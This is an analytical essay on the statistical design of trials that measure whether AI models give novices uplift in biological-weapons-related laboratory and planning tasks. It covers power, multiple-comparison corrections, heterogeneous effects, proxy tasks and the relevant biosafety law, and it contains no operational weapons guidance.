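Hong and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. Detecting that difference with 90% power required about 75 people per arm, so they aimed for 160 participants in total to allow for dropouts.

The sample-size calculation used a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only a benefit from the model. A two-sided test would have needed about 92 people per arm. A one-sided test suits a halt condition, since nobody would halt training because a model made novices worse. But it doubles the chance of falsely finding a benefit, from 2.5% to 5%.

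The larger problem was that most of the assumed success rates were far too high. For the internet arm, the assumed rates were 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in DNA assembly and 42% in virus production. The actual cell culture rate was close, at 55%, but Active Site reports 18% for DNA assembly and 12% for virus production. Among people with models, the assumed rate for DNA assembly was 85.5%, and only 16% succeeded. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. This kept the random assignment intact but probably lowered the completion rates further.

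After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the 6.6% success rate they had observed in the internet arm. They expressed effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the two arms. At that base rate, an odds ratio of 2 means that about 12.4% of the AI arm would succeed, and an odds ratio of 3 means about 17.5%. The trial had about 36% power to detect the first effect and 73% to detect the second. The simple formula gives slightly lower figures, about 33% and 67%. The true power may be lower still, because so few people succeeded that the researchers switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts.

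The specialists surveyed for the companion forecasting study expected success rates of 12% and 27%. Planning around those figures would have helped, but the organisers would have calculated that they needed nearly 120 people per arm, which is still far too few for the rates they found. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give more people time to finish. Organisers of a trial on a new task will often face the same difficulty, because they need the base rate to choose the sample size and may not know it until people have tried the task.

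### Why a null result does not show that a model is safe

With 36% power, a trial will miss a real effect of that size nearly two times out of three. A non-significant result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence against the effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state clearly what an uplift study does and does not have the power to show, especially when limited resources have kept the sample small.

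A halt agreement would need an equivalence test, which checks whether uplift is below a stated margin. The risk ratio for Active Site's primary endpoint had a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so it would pass with a margin of 3 and fail with a margin of 2. It would fail at 2 even though fewer people succeeded in the AI arm than in the internet arm.

Showing that uplift is low can take more people than detecting that it is high. If the base rate is 6.6% and the model has no effect, a trial would need about 460 people per arm for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the uplift ratio ends below 2. If the true ratio is 1.42, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical task, the trial would need about 1,600 per arm because this ratio is closer to 2.

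Even if none of the 77 people with models had finished, the trial could not have ruled out a true success rate of nearly 4%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{77}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 3.8%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives a similar answer. After no successes among $n$ people, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, which here is 3/77, or 3.9%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, about 3,000 people would have to try and all of them fail.

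The Los Alamos pilot's researchers suggest at least 100 people in the AI arm as a starting point for detecting uplift that leads to success about 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 will succeed. A trial would need about 300 people in that arm for a 95% chance of at least one success, and one success would not show that the model had caused it.

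### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

The simplest way to limit false positives in a trial with many outcomes is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each is tested at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it reduces power. Power of 80% would drop to about 50%, and restoring it would take about 70% more participants.

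This loss of power became controversial after OpenAI published its 2024 trial of GPT-4. The company measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty on five tasks, and analysed the experts and students separately. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

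Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. In his view, researchers need it when they search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether access to a model makes people more accurate. He also objected that each combination of group and access had only 25 people, and that a non-significant result cannot prove there is no effect.

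Marcus is right that a single primary endpoint chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI's account does not appear to name total accuracy as a primary endpoint, and choosing it after seeing the results would raise the risk of a false positive. Marcus also called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

Some of Marcus's other arguments show why researchers make corrections. He notes that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. But with only five high scorers, a split at least this favourable to GPT-4 would occur about 17% of the time even if the model made no difference, and this was one of ten such comparisons. Marcus also notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin tosses are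 independent, and these results weren't, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly abler people, it could have come out ahead on every task for that reason alone.

Walsh (2024), writing about the two early planning trials, explains that without the correction, OpenAI's result would have been evidence that a chatbot might help people with harmful intentions. If a halt had depended on that result, the choice of correction could have decided whether training stopped. OpenAI warned that standard methods mainly guard against false positives, while missing a real effect may be far more harmful when testing for dangerous capabilities.

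Later trials have differed on whether to correct for multiple comparisons. Gupta and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction. Hong and colleagues did not correct for their separate laboratory tasks, because they regarded each as a distinct skill and thought a correction would be too conservative. One of their most striking results, the benefit in cell culture among regular attenders, had a p-value of 0.025, but a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks in their secondary analysis would have required 0.0125. A halt agreement would have to settle how to handle multiple comparisons before anyone saw the data, preferably by naming one primary endpoint.

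### Why a team counts once

RAND's 2024 study had 15 teams of three people, according to Walsh. RAND gave models to whole teams rather than to individual members, and each team wrote one plan and received one set of scores. The study therefore produced only 15 results to compare, although it had 45 participants.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a team and $\rho$ is the correlation between its members' results. If those results were unrelated, $\rho$ would be 0 and each person would count in full. In RAND's study, the members of each team of three shared one result, so $\rho$ was 1, the design effect was 3, and the 45 participants provided only as much information as 15 independent ones.

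With four teams in one arm and eleven in the other, the study had 80% power only to detect a difference in average score of at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is more than the typical spread between teams. Walsh notes that the team with the most experience of language models averaged almost twice the score of comparable teams, so that spread was probably large.

Studying teams can still be sensible, since some attackers work in groups, but organisers must then recruit three people for every result. Extra graders cannot make up for this. Gupta and colleagues averaged four to six expert ratings into one score per plan, which made the scores more reliable but did not add participants.

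### Ways to get more from the same participants

Measuring intermediate steps is the easiest way to increase a trial's statistical power. Active Site says it could detect differences better on individual tasks and steps, where success rates were closer to 50%. The formula supports this if a model multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at each level of difficulty. Detecting a doubling of the odds then takes about 400 people per arm at a base rate of 6.6%, but about 130 at 50%.

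The advantage of testing single steps can disappear if a model helps a little at every stage. If it raises the success rate from 40% to 48% on each of three independent tasks, detecting the effect takes about 600 people per arm on any one task and about 570 on the full sequence, where the gains multiply. Combining the results of several steps would still help. But success at one step is weaker evidence about weapons than success at the whole sequence, as Active Site acknowledges.

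The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing the work into segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. This produces more data from each participant and shows where people get stuck. But someone then has to give working materials to participants whose own have failed, and an attacker may not have that help.

Ordered outcomes record how far each person got, so someone who failed at the last step counts for more than someone who never started. Hong and colleagues analysed these outcomes with a model that estimates a single odds ratio for reaching a later stage, which assumes that access to AI changes the odds by the same factor at every stage. That assumption looks doubtful for DNA assembly, where the AI arm was ahead at every step except the last. A high odds ratio might therefore mostly reflect early progress, while making a weapon requires the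 final steps too.

A pooled Bayesian model uses data from tasks with many successes to make estimates for tasks with few successes more precise. Hong and colleagues used one to estimate a risk ratio of 1.32 for the full core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Compared with the interval from the direct comparison, pooling raised the lower end a lot but reduced the upper end only a little, and the upper end matters more for deciding whether a model is safe. Pooling also lets results from handling liquids influence the estimate for producing a virus, even though about 80% of people succeeded at handling liquids. This could mislead if models help with easy tasks but not with hard ones, or the reverse.

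Crossover designs test each person both with and without the model, which removes much of the noise from differences in talent. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial needs only a quarter as many people as a trial with separate arms. But people learn during the trial, which makes the second-day gains in Gupta and colleagues' crossover group hard to interpret. Randomising the order helps, but people who use the model first keep what they learned from it when they lose access, which makes the model look less useful than it was. Crossovers suit short computer tasks better than eight-week laboratory studies. They are also poor at measuring lasting gains in skill, which might be what an attacker wants from a model.

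Larger samples avoid these compromises, but quadrupling the sample only halves the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes using language models in place of human respondents, because extra simulated responses cost almost nothing. That would not work for a wet-lab trial, because simulated novices cannot make physical mistakes such as contaminating a cell culture. If the simulation is also wrong about how novices behave, adding more simulated novices makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

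The Los Alamos researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power. On the first attempt in their pilot, 3 of 5 people with a model completed all three days' work, compared with 1 of 5 without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise about 26% of the time. The researchers argue that people vary too much, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies. They would rather collect detailed records of how people use models and where they go wrong. They also say that uplift studies do not currently serve "go/no-go" decisions. A halt condition would require such a decision, so their argument is a serious objection to basing a halt condition on uplift trials.

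### Why samples stay small

Suitable participants are hard to find. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to plan attacks on paper. Over 2,000 registered, but only 527 were usable after checks on their education and other details. Hong and colleagues needed novices who could attend four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and supervised its experts in person at a secure site.

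Laboratory space is a tighter limit. Active Site ran morning and afternoon sessions to have enough workstations, and the two arms worked in separate spaces. Detecting a doubling from 1% would require 2,300 people per arm, which on the same premises would take 30 rounds of eight weeks, or more than four and a half years.

Written plans can be tested without a laboratory, but experts have to grade them. Participants in Gupta and colleagues' crossover study each wrote two plans, about 700 in total. Each plan was rated four to six times, so 67 specialists made roughly 2,800 to 4,200 assessments. Walsh points out that a narrower task requires less grading. OpenAI used standard tasks, so one or two people could grade all 100 participants, whereas RAND needed many experts to grade 15 open-ended plans. A narrower task makes a larger trial practical, but gives less reason to think that the result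 applies to other kinds of attack.

Cost also limits the size of trials. According to Walsh, OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. OpenAI said that security and participants' time accounted for most of the costs it could not reduce. It also deliberately kept the sample small to limit how many people were exposed to sensitive information. The Los Alamos researchers suggest that a consortium could share the cost of one or more large trials, then use the results to build cheaper tests that could be rerun on each new model. Those tests would measure uplift only as long as people had much the same difficulties and models helped with them in much the same ways.

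## Can a small average effect hide a few people who gain a great deal?

Yes. Suppose a model does nothing for 98% of people but raises the chance of completing a dangerous task by 50 percentage points for the other 2%. The average effect is 2% of 50 points, or one point. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 10,000 people per arm to detect a one-point rise from the 6.6% success rate in Active Site's internet arm.

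A smaller trial might not include anyone who gains. If the model helps 2% of people, an AI arm of 77 has about a 21% chance (0.98⁷⁷) of including none of them. Even people who gain a lot will sometimes fail, so each participant has only a 1% chance of succeeding because of the model. That leaves a 46% chance that the arm has no extra successes. The median sample in the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was only 110. With 55 people in the AI arm, the chance of missing everyone who gains rises to 33%.

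A bigger trial would measure the average more precisely, but it would not show that a few people accounted for all of it, because the AI arm would have the same expected success rate and random variation if everyone's chance of success rose by one percentage point instead. *Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates this with four graphs that all have an average effect of 0.1. In one, everybody gains the same amount, and in another, the average comes from occasional large effects.

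### Why a trial cannot identify the people who gained

On a pass-or-fail task, some people would succeed with or without the model and some would fail either way. Others would succeed only with the model, and a few might succeed only without it, perhaps because it misleads them. Each participant works either with the model or without it, so nobody can tell whether a particular success in the AI arm depended on the model. The difference in success rates between the arms equals the share of people the model helped minus the share it harmed.

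Even a randomised trial therefore cannot determine what share of people benefit without strong, untestable assumptions. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes this point as commonly misunderstood. But the results do limit how large or small that share could be, and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the tightest possible limits from the outcomes in the two arms.

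In Active Site's cell culture task, 55.3% of the internet arm and 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded. Leaving chance aside, models must have helped at least 13.5% of people, the gap between the arms. They can have helped at most 44.7%, because the other 55.3% would have succeeded with the internet alone. At that upper limit, models would also have caused 31.2% of people to fail.

In the AI arm, 5.2% of participants completed the full core sequence, so the share helped to do so by the model lies between zero and 5.2%. The low success rate also limits how many people can have made large gains. Anyone whose chance of success rises by 50 percentage points has at least a 50% chance with the model, so if 5.2% of people succeed, at most 10.4% can have gained that much. Allowing for the small sample raises this limit to about 25%. The trial is therefore good evidence that models did not turn a third of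 novices into competent virus makers, but it cannot rule out large gains for 2% or even 10% of them.

Stronger assumptions give narrower limits. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) describes earlier work by Charles Manski, who derived limits by assuming that a treatment never harms anyone. Under that assumption, models helped exactly 13.5% of people with cell culture. But the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, so the assumption would be hard to defend for the trial as a whole.

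Another common assumption is rank invariance, which means that people keep the same order of performance with and without the treatment. Without this assumption, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) finds that a compulsory repayment schedule would reduce costs for at least 28% of borrowers, a figure that rises to about 90% when the assumption is added. In an uplift trial, rank invariance would mean that the novice who does best with a search engine would also do best with a model. That seems doubtful, since the two require somewhat different skills.

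### Comparing the best performers in each arm

A decision to halt training might only require knowing whether the best people with a model outperform the best people without one, not who gained. A quantile treatment effect measures this. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines it as the difference between a quantile of outcomes with treatment, such as the score that only the top tenth exceed, and the same quantile without treatment. Random assignment is enough to estimate it, although the top tenth in each arm may be different sorts of people.

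Estimating quantile effects requires a graded score. On a pass/fail test that only about 5% of people pass, the 90th percentile in both arms is a fail, so the quantile effect is zero. The estimate also depends on very few people. In an arm of 77, the 95% confidence interval for the 90th percentile runs roughly from the 14th-highest score to the third-highest. For the top 2%, only one or two scores would be available. Zhang and colleagues report the average for the top half of performers alongside the overall average, but half the sample is far too broad a group to reveal rare exceptional users.

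*Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests for quantiles of individual effects, including how large the effects are among the people most affected. The tests build on methods that rank participants' outcomes. Active Site's primary endpoint had only nine successes, so there would be little to rank.

Giving each person many short tasks is a more direct way to find exceptional users. If one person answers 50 questions with a model and 50 similar ones without it, and gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error on that person's gain is about 20 percentage points, so a gain of 50 points would stand out. This is impractical for laboratory work that takes eight weeks per attempt.

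### Do some kinds of people gain more?

Researchers can also test whether people with a particular trait, such as previous laboratory experience, gain more than others, but this takes far more participants than testing the average effect. If half the participants have the trait, each group supplies half the data, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The difference between the groups therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains.

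If the difference in effect between two groups is as large as the average effect, detecting it takes four times as many participants. An earlier post with the same title (2018) uses the example of a difference half as large, which takes 16 times as many. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has about 11% power to detect a difference that small. The statistics blog Data Colada gives a more favourable case, in which the effect disappears in one group, but testing for the difference still takes at least 400 people if the original study had 100. All these figures assume equal groups. If only 2% of people have the relevant trait, even a trial of 640 would include about 13 people with it.

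Active Site's trial was too small to reveal much about subgroups. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroup differences only in cell culture because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. They found no significant evidence that the benefit of models depended on nonverbal reasoning, prior biology experience, prior experience with models or the number of YouTube searches.

People with higher reasoning scores did better. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with roughly double the odds of success, and the association was nearly the same in both arms, so reasoning ability seemed to predict success but not uplift. However, the confidence interval is so wide that the model's effect on the odds could more than halve, or more than double, with each standard deviation of reasoning ability. Only 127 people took the reasoning test, at the end of the study. They averaged about 115,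 on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so these novices were probably more able than most people.

Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but this comparison is hard to interpret because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

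Cell culture was also a poor task for finding large gains. More than half of people succeeded without AI, and someone who already has a 55% chance of success cannot gain 50 percentage points. Large gains had more room to appear in DNA assembly and virus production, but those tasks had too few successes to test. The subgroup results are weak evidence that gains don't depend strongly on the traits Hong and colleagues measured, and they provide almost no evidence about rare large gains. The pooled estimate of 1.42 doesn't help detect such gains either, since the statistical model behind it allows people to differ in skill but apparently not in how much AI helps them.

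### Should trials measure typical novices or exceptional attackers?

People who study biological risks from AI disagree about whom trials should test. One side argues that misuse depends on a few capable and motivated people, so trials of ordinary novices are misleading. Some past attackers had relevant training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before its 1995 nerve gas attack, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, and that researchers cannot recruit real attackers.

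People with some training may also benefit from models earlier than novices, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If so, a halt condition based on novices would take effect late. Skill with AI could matter in the same way. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after spending six months learning about it.

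But greater expertise does not always mean greater uplift. *Causal quartets* includes a pattern in which effects are large only in an intermediate zone. Weapons work could plausibly follow this pattern, with beginners unable to use a model's help and experts not needing it. People with partial training would then be the greatest concern. OpenAI's 2024 trial found a larger gain among experts than among students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

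The other side argues that the risk depends on how many people gain. Novices far outnumber experts, and Zhang and colleagues argue that models are enlarging the pool of people who could get enough specialist knowledge to attempt misuse. On this view, a single impressive success shows what is possible but does not show systematic uplift. Active Site's results support that caution, because five people finished the core sequence without a model. One brilliant performance in the AI arm would therefore have been no evidence that the model was responsible.

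A few successes can be strong evidence if success without a model is known to be extremely rare. If only 0.1% of people succeed unaided, the chance of two or more successes in an arm of 77 people is about 0.3% when the model has no effect. But it would take thousands of people to establish the 0.1% rate.

The expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average gain in success rate among the people who attempt. If 1,000 people each make one attempt, the expected number is ten whether each gains one percentage point or 20 of them gain 50 points and the rest gain nothing. The average gain is therefore the right measure for estimating extra successful attacks, even when a few people account for all of it, provided it is taken over likely attackers.

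A trial's volunteers may not resemble those attackers. If the exceptional 2% are five times as likely as other people to attempt an attack, they will make up about 9% of attackers. The average gain among attackers will then be 4.6 points, so a trial of ordinary volunteers that correctly measures a gain of one point will understate the danger almost fivefold.

The same calculation can compare novices with experts. Suppose a country has 100 million adults without biology training and 100,000 with advanced training, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. These figures are invented, as are the gains in the table:

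| Group | Attempts | Gain in success rate | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 0.1 points | 0.1 |
| Trained biologists | 0.1 | 50 points | 0.05 |
| Trained biologists, if ten times as likely to attempt an attack | 1 | 50 points | 0.5 |

A tiny gain among novices can matter more than a huge gain among experts, but the experts' gain matters more if they are somewhat more willing to attack. No uplift trial measures willingness to attack. The calculation also counts every success equally, though a skilled attacker might do more harm.

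Testing people with some training is more practical than testing novices, since a halt condition could not realistically depend on detecting a gain of 0.1 points among novices. A very small trial would be enough to detect a gain of 50 points among a known group.

### Trials designed to find exceptional gains

Screening could make such a small trial possible. If organisers could identify the 2% of people who gain 50 points, they would need only about 15 per arm, and could find them by screening about 1,500 people. An imperfect test that raised the share of such people among participants from 2% to 20% would raise the average effect to ten points and reduce the number needed per arm from 10,000 to about 160. The estimates of 15 and 160 assume that the people selected succeed no more often without a model than other novices do.

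The main obstacle is that nobody knows which traits to look for. Reasoning ability did not predict uplift in Active Site's trial. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models performed better on computer tasks, but deferring would have worked badly in DNA assembly, where the models were often wrong. Skill with AI seems a more promising criterion. Some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested selecting participants for this skill, or grouping people by experience and randomising within each group.

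Organisers could instead hold a tryout in which everyone uses a model on short tasks, then randomly assign the best performers to the two arms. Random assignment has to come after the selection, or the organisers would be comparing the best performers in one arm with the ordinary members of the other. Some people will do well in the tryout by luck. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, the top tenth will be about 1.75 standard deviations above average in score but only about 0.9 in ability. As in a crossover trial, participants may also keep what they learned from the model, which would make uplift look smaller.

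Testing teams instead of individuals can reduce the number of people a trial needs, if one exceptional member can raise the whole team's performance. About 6% of randomly formed teams of three would include one of the 2% who gain a great deal, so the average gain per team would be nearly three percentage points. At a base rate of 6.6%, the trial would need about 4,000 people per arm instead of 10,000. It would need far fewer if every team included a skilled model user, but the teams in the internet arm would then have to be equally capable, and in RAND's 2024 study they were not.

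Another weakness of Active Site's study is that it stopped everyone after eight weeks. Organisers could instead let the ten people who had progressed furthest in each arm continue for several more months under the same conditions. This would show how far the strongest novices get with and without a model, but the trial could detect only a very large difference. If 10% of the selected internet group succeeded, nearly 80% of the selected AI group would have to succeed for the trial to have 80% power. Giving talented people months of practice would also create risks.

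Success by selected participants is easier to dismiss as unrepresentative, and Paskov and colleagues note that curated samples are often smaller. Failure would be more reassuring, because if strong candidates with a good model and plenty of time could not complete the work, ordinary novices probably couldn't either. But if all 30 people in such a group failed, the true success rate for people like them could still be nearly 10%.

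## Why do trials use harmless substitute tasks, and what can those not show?

No trial can count how many participants make a working weapon, because making one is a crime, so organisers set harmless proxy tasks instead. A proxy can show whether a model helps with one step, but how much the model would help with a real attack also depends on the other steps, some of which have no harmless version.

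### What the law forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, does much the same for toxic chemicals. Both treaties require members to enforce the ban at home, and members do so through criminal law. The United States has separate federal statutes for biological and chemical weapons, and Britain has had a Biological Weapons Act since 1974.

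Both treaties allow protective work, such as developing vaccines or testing gas masks, and an organiser might argue that an uplift trial is protective research. That argument could perhaps justify handling a small amount of a dangerous agent. It would be very hard to apply to a trial whose primary endpoint was a usable weapon, because every success would create what the treaties ban. Other governments would also have only the organiser's word that the purpose was protective.

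Biosafety and security rules make it difficult to run a trial in which novices grow a dangerous pathogen, even if they stop short of making a weapon. In the United States, the select agent regulations restrict who may possess listed pathogens and toxins, and each person who handles one needs government approval. As a condition of its grants, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also requires compliance with its biosafety guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft policy that NIH (2026) outlined in August would extend these guidelines to all biomedical laboratory research with known or potential biohazards.

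US policy on dual-use research has been unsettled since 2025. A 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, the White House ordered new restrictions on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

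The United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July. The new policy bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by making an agent more dangerous or recreating an extinct one. Research that might do so needs an independent review before it can be funded. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects that NIH has already flagged on hold until the agency has its own rules. Guidance for institutions was due by 17 November.

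This policy barely applies to uplift trials as organisers now run them. It prohibits purely computational research only if a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part, and it "strongly" encourages but does not require institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. Its categories also classify research by what it does to a biological agent, not by what it enables people to do. A privately funded trial could therefore teach novices dangerous skills using harmless materials and still comply with the policy.

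### Who protects people outside the trial?

An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, mainly protects participants. It checks that volunteers understand the study, can leave it and do not face unreasonable risks. Under U.S. federal rules, boards should weigh those risks against the expected benefits, including the knowledge gained, but should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge.

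This works well for most research, but the volunteers in an uplift trial may be in little danger. The greater danger is that a participant, or a reader of the published results, later uses what they learned to hurt someone else. The potential victims have not consented, and the danger to them grows as models improve.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes ethics boards, biosafety committees and animal-care committees as the three pillars of oversight at research institutions. Biosafety committees do consider risks to outsiders, and the draft NIH policy would require institutions to report any release with "potential for community risk". But these committees deal mainly with accidents. None of the three has the main job of deciding whether a study might give dangerous knowledge to someone who would misuse it.

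To fill this gap, Active Site used an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists, which advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers) and Sentinel Bio, each had one seat on the board. Hong and colleagues report that Advarra, a separate commercial review board, approved the protocol and all its amendments.

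None of the rules described above appears to require an advisory board for a trial that uses harmless materials, so another organiser could go without one or choose more lenient experts.

### What each kind of proxy leaves out

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is "one small step" towards an attack. An attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra calls the end-to-end risk "really hard to test", so researchers rely on tests of individual parts of the process.

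Of the substitute tasks, written plans cover the most steps, but participants don't carry them out. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues chose the agent and the target, and participants planned the rest, from obtaining materials to carrying out the attack. Experts then estimated each plan's chance of success. For plans made with the model's help, the most cautious of the experts' average estimates for delivering a weapon were 7% in the biological domain and 23% in the radiological one.

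Nobody can check whether plans that experts rate at 7% would succeed 7% of the time. Gupta and colleagues compared the ratings with how often known real-world attempts had succeeded, which gives some basis for judging them, although most of those attempts probably predate useful AI models. Only Active Site's trial has directly tested expert forecasts about novices in a laboratory, and the forecasts were much too high in both arms.

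Computer-based questions test a real step directly when that step is done on a computer, such as analysing a genetic sequence. They do not test obtaining and handling materials, building a weapon or using it. Participants are also given the problem, whereas someone working alone must first notice that something has gone wrong and work out what to ask.

Of the substitute tasks, only wet-lab work with harmless materials tests physical skills. Hong and colleagues' trial still left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and everything an attacker would do after making an agent. It also tested the tasks separately. For example, the organisers supplied the DNA for virus production, so no participant had to rely on DNA they had assembled themselves.

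Leaving out the step of obtaining materials is a serious omission because an attacker may be caught there. Companies that sell DNA by mail order screen customers' requests. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from 13 October the US standard requires these companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. As of 2 October, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. Obtaining materials can therefore become easier or harder from one month to the next, even if the models do not change.

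None of these proxies tests motivation. Guerra asks whether a model might encourage someone to cause harm, but a trial cannot measure this if the organisers give every participant the same goal.

### Two questions about validity

A trial has construct validity if its tasks and measurements capture the ability that matters. A multiple-choice virology test has poor construct validity as a measure of laboratory skill. A trial has external validity if its results hold for other people, places and times. Most of the participants in Active Site's trial were undergraduates from around Boston, and half were studying biological sciences. The results may not apply to a trained chemist, or to the same students with a newer model. Recruiting more students similar to those in the trial would make the estimate more precise but would not improve either kind of validity.

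Construct validity depends partly on where organisers set the threshold for success. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants were in which arm. They did this because of limits in the experiment, and the change was probably reasonable. But no fixed amount of a harmless virus corresponds to being able to make a dangerous one.

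The comparison group can also misrepresent what an attacker would use without the new model. Active Site's trial compared people using frontier models with people who had internet access but no AI. An attacker today could download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. RAND tested several and found their capabilities quite close to those of frontier models. A trial whose comparison group has no AI will therefore overstate what one new model adds.

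Comparing each new model with the best free alternative can hide a large total rise in capability, because each step can look small. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues likened this to boiling a frog. A halt agreement would need to specify which comparison it uses.

### A chain of five steps

Suppose an attack takes five steps. Without a model, an attacker who reaches a given step has a 40% chance of completing it if it is one of the first two, and a 50% chance if it is one of the last three. Multiplying the five chances gives a 2% chance of completing the attack. If a model doubles the chance at each of the first two steps and doesn't change the others, the overall chance quadruples to 8%.

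Now suppose that a trial covers the first four steps and the fifth has no safe proxy. The trial would find that the model raises success from 4% to 16%. This result is compatible with very different outcomes for the whole attack:

| Chance of success at the untested fifth step | Whole attack without the model | Whole attack with the model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with or without the model | 2% | 8% | 4 |
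| 0.1% with or without the model | 0.004% | 0.016% | 4 |
| 0.1% without, 10% with | 0.004% | 1.6% | 400 |

Among 1,000 attackers, the model would add 60 successful attacks in the top row and about 0.1 in the middle row. A halt condition based only on the risk ratio would give the same result in both cases. In the bottom row, most of the uplift comes at the untested step.

Multiplying success rates from separate tasks can also underestimate how many people would complete all of them, if the same people tend to succeed at each. In Active Site's internet arm, about 55% of people succeeded at cell culture, 18% at DNA assembly and 12% at virus production. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the arm completed all three.

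Part of the gap comes from the trial's design. People had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the 12% already accounts for that step. Leaving cell culture out of the multiplication gives about 2.2%, still a third of the actual figure. Only five people finished, so luck could have contributed, but people who were good at one task were probably often good at another.

The same overlap can reduce uplift. In the five-step example, suppose the same 40% of people succeed at both the first and second steps. If the model raises this to the same 80% at both steps, the number of people who complete both only doubles. Multiplying the two doublings would wrongly suggest that it quadruples.

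### Do proxies understate the danger or overstate it?

Luca Righetti, a senior author of Active Site's trial, wrote for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. There are good reasons to expect errors in both directions.

A trial may understate the danger partly because participants have limited time. Active Site's participants had about 156 hours in all, and the organisers did not let them study the tasks at home. An attacker could keep trying for years. If each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance. If a model doubles the chance per attempt to 20%, ten attempts give 89%. Going from one attempt to ten raises the model's advantage from 10 percentage points to 24, but lowers the risk ratio from 2 to about 1.4. A short trial can therefore understate the gain in successful attacks while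 overstating the risk ratio.

Participants may also use models badly. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what went wrong in an experiment. METR points out that many people are slow to learn to use AI well, and that other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

Organisers may also have chosen an unnecessarily hard route. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the low completion rate on Active Site's harder tasks is less reassuring than it looks. But a simpler path would also be easier to follow without a model, so the uplift could be smaller even if the danger is greater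 than the trial suggests.

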